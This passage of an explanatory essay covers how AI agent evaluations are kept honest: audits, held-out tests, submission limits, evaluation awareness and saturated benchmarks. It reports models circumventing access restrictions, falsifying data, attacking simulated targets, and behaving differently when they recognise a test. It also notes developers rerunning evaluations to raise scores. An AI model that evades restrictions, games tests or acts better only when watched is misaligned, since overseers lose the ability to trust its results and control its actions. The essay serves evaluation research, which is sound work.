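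Fresh tasks avoid some of these problems. LiveBench, for example, updates its questions every month from recent sources, so a model is unlikely to have seen the answers in training. But developers can still specialise if every new batch tests the same abilities. New batches also contain new faults and may be harder or easier than the old ones, so the evaluator has to rerun older agents before comparing scores. Keeping an evaluation current therefore takes a lot of work. Truong and colleagues report that HELM, a public evaluation project, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers produced hundreds every year. The invoicing team can get new tasks with less work because its customers keep reporting new bugs.

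### Audits, held-out checks and limits on submissions

Random audits suit a team that can't check everything. If the engineers read 12 of agent B's 120 passes, chosen at random, they have a 97% chance of seeing at least one of the 30 false ones. For agent A, with 4 false passes among 112, an audit of the same size has a 37% chance. A small audit finds common faults quickly but often misses rare ones. If audits catch one false claim in ten, they deter exaggeration only when the penalty for getting caught is more than nine times the developer's gain from a successful false claim.

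The evaluator can also hold some checks back, so that nobody uses them to train an agent or choose between versions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes several tests that the company built after training ended. In one, the agent should respect a restriction it meets during office work, such as an "access denied" error. At the highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the restriction in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. Results on such tests are better evidence than results on training tasks that good behaviour carries over to new situations.

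A check stops being held out once somebody acts on the result. If Astra had scored badly and OpenAI had revised it until the score improved, the company would have needed another test to find out whether the improvement was real. The drawback of holding a check back is that developers can't use it to find and fix faults.

Limits on submissions reduce the role of luck in a developer's best score, which was a problem with the private variants on Chatbot Arena. But a strict limit could block legitimate corrections. OpenAI revised Astra's results on HealthBench, a medical test, 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the original run. But Fortune describes re-running evaluations under different conditions as a known way to maximise scores. Outsiders can't easily tell a correction from a search for a better number, so developers should publish every run and the reason for each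 rerun.

### When an agent recognises the test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish a test from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models to classify records of conversations and agent runs, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest among that company's models. These scores measure how well a model can recognise a test when asked. A model that isn't asked may not consider the question, or may consider it and behave no differently.

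OpenAI's system card for Astra includes evidence that the model was aware of being tested without anyone prompting it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra for deception and sabotage and read its written reasoning. At one high effort setting, Astra expressed awareness of being in a test in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra's rate was 50.6%. Astra seldom misbehaved. In one task it falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo nevertheless concluded that the low rates of misbehavior were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because Astra so often expressed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short. OpenAI suggests that evaluators can treat tests in which a model reasons about its grading much like contaminated ones.

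An agent that recognises a test may behave better because it thinks somebody is watching, or worse because it thinks its actions have no consequences, so its score can be too high or too low. Suppose an agent recognises half of its test runs as tests and breaks a rule in 3% of all test runs. If it breaks the rule in 1% of the runs it recognises and 5% of the others, we should expect a rate of 5% in real use. If those two figures are swapped, we should expect 1%.

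An agent can also appear to improve just because it recognises more tests. Suppose it breaks a rule 1% of the time when it recognises a test and 5% of the time when it doesn't. If a new version recognises 41.1% of tests instead of 27.7%, the measured rate falls from 3.9% to 3.4%, although the agent behaves no better on real tasks.

Some of Astra's bad results are hard to interpret because it may have suspected that its targets were fake. In simulated security tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the institute doesn't yet know how much this influenced its actions. If Astra attacks only targets that it correctly believes are fake, these tests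 are much weaker evidence about what it would do to real ones.

A model may recognize a test without saying so, so counting the times it mentions being tested gives only a lower bound on its awareness. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a tool that translates a model's internal activity into text. In one long simulated conversation, the model behaved well while giving a user emotional support. Nobody had mentioned grading, but the translations described the conversation as a graded exercise. Anthropic mostly examined runs that its monitoring had flagged, so its findings don't show how common this unstated awareness is.

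So far, developers have measured only modest effects of test awareness on behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports much more verbalized awareness of being tested than in earlier models, but only modest effects on behaviour. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being in a test, some kinds of misaligned behaviour increased modestly, according to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*.

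More realistic tests can reduce the problem. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its staff's past work and had Astra and Sol continue them with simulated tools. Astra still showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of these runs, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra received 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol, and 57% fewer when OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness. Stated awareness therefore doesn't explain the improvement, though unstated awareness still might. A buyer with records of its own work could run a similar test, then compare the results with what its staff find once the agent is in use.

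### When to retire a score

If a score keeps rising while a held-out measure doesn't, that is a strong reason to stop relying on the score. Suppose an agent's public score rises from 76% to 84% over several versions, but its success rate on the invoicing team's newest bugs stays at 60%. The public score has probably stopped measuring what the team needs, but before the team stops relying on it, they should check that their own test could have detected an improvement. With 200 different bugs for each version, the difference between two success rates near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so the test could easily miss a real gain of several points.

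Success on supposedly impossible tasks is another warning, as it was for SWE-bench Verified. It is most informative when no honest solution could reliably pass, for instance because the tests require a name that is not in the instructions. Success on tasks that experts merely consider too hard is a poor warning, because models now solve many of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very difficult mathematics problems.

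Astra also scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 and 100% on ExploitBench. When leading agents all score this close to the maximum, the score can no longer rank them, because one faulty task could reverse their order.

A score near the ceiling can still be useful if the remaining failures matter and the test is large. In one test of malicious instructions hidden in outside content, OpenAI's models improved from resisting 96.23% of attacks to 99.79%, which cut the failure rate from 3.77% to 0.21%, about one eighteenth of its earlier level. Scores near the ceiling are more of a problem in tests of dangerous abilities. Anthropic classed a Mythos 5.1 result on running online influence campaigns as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people.

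Evaluation awareness can also be a reason to withhold a score. Anthropic did not publish full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on a set of extreme scenarios, such as an opportunity for blackmail, because the model often remarked that it was being tested (quoted in Willison, 2025). The set contained many variants of only three scenarios, so Anthropic expected that the model had also recognised the other variants as tests without saying so.

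A retired test can still show whether a new version has lost an old ability. OpenAI, for example, reruns attacks that worked on earlier models. Before switching to a new test, the evaluator should run several agents on both the old and new tests. Otherwise, if scores drop from 80% to 45%, nobody will know whether the new tasks are harder or the old scores were inflated.
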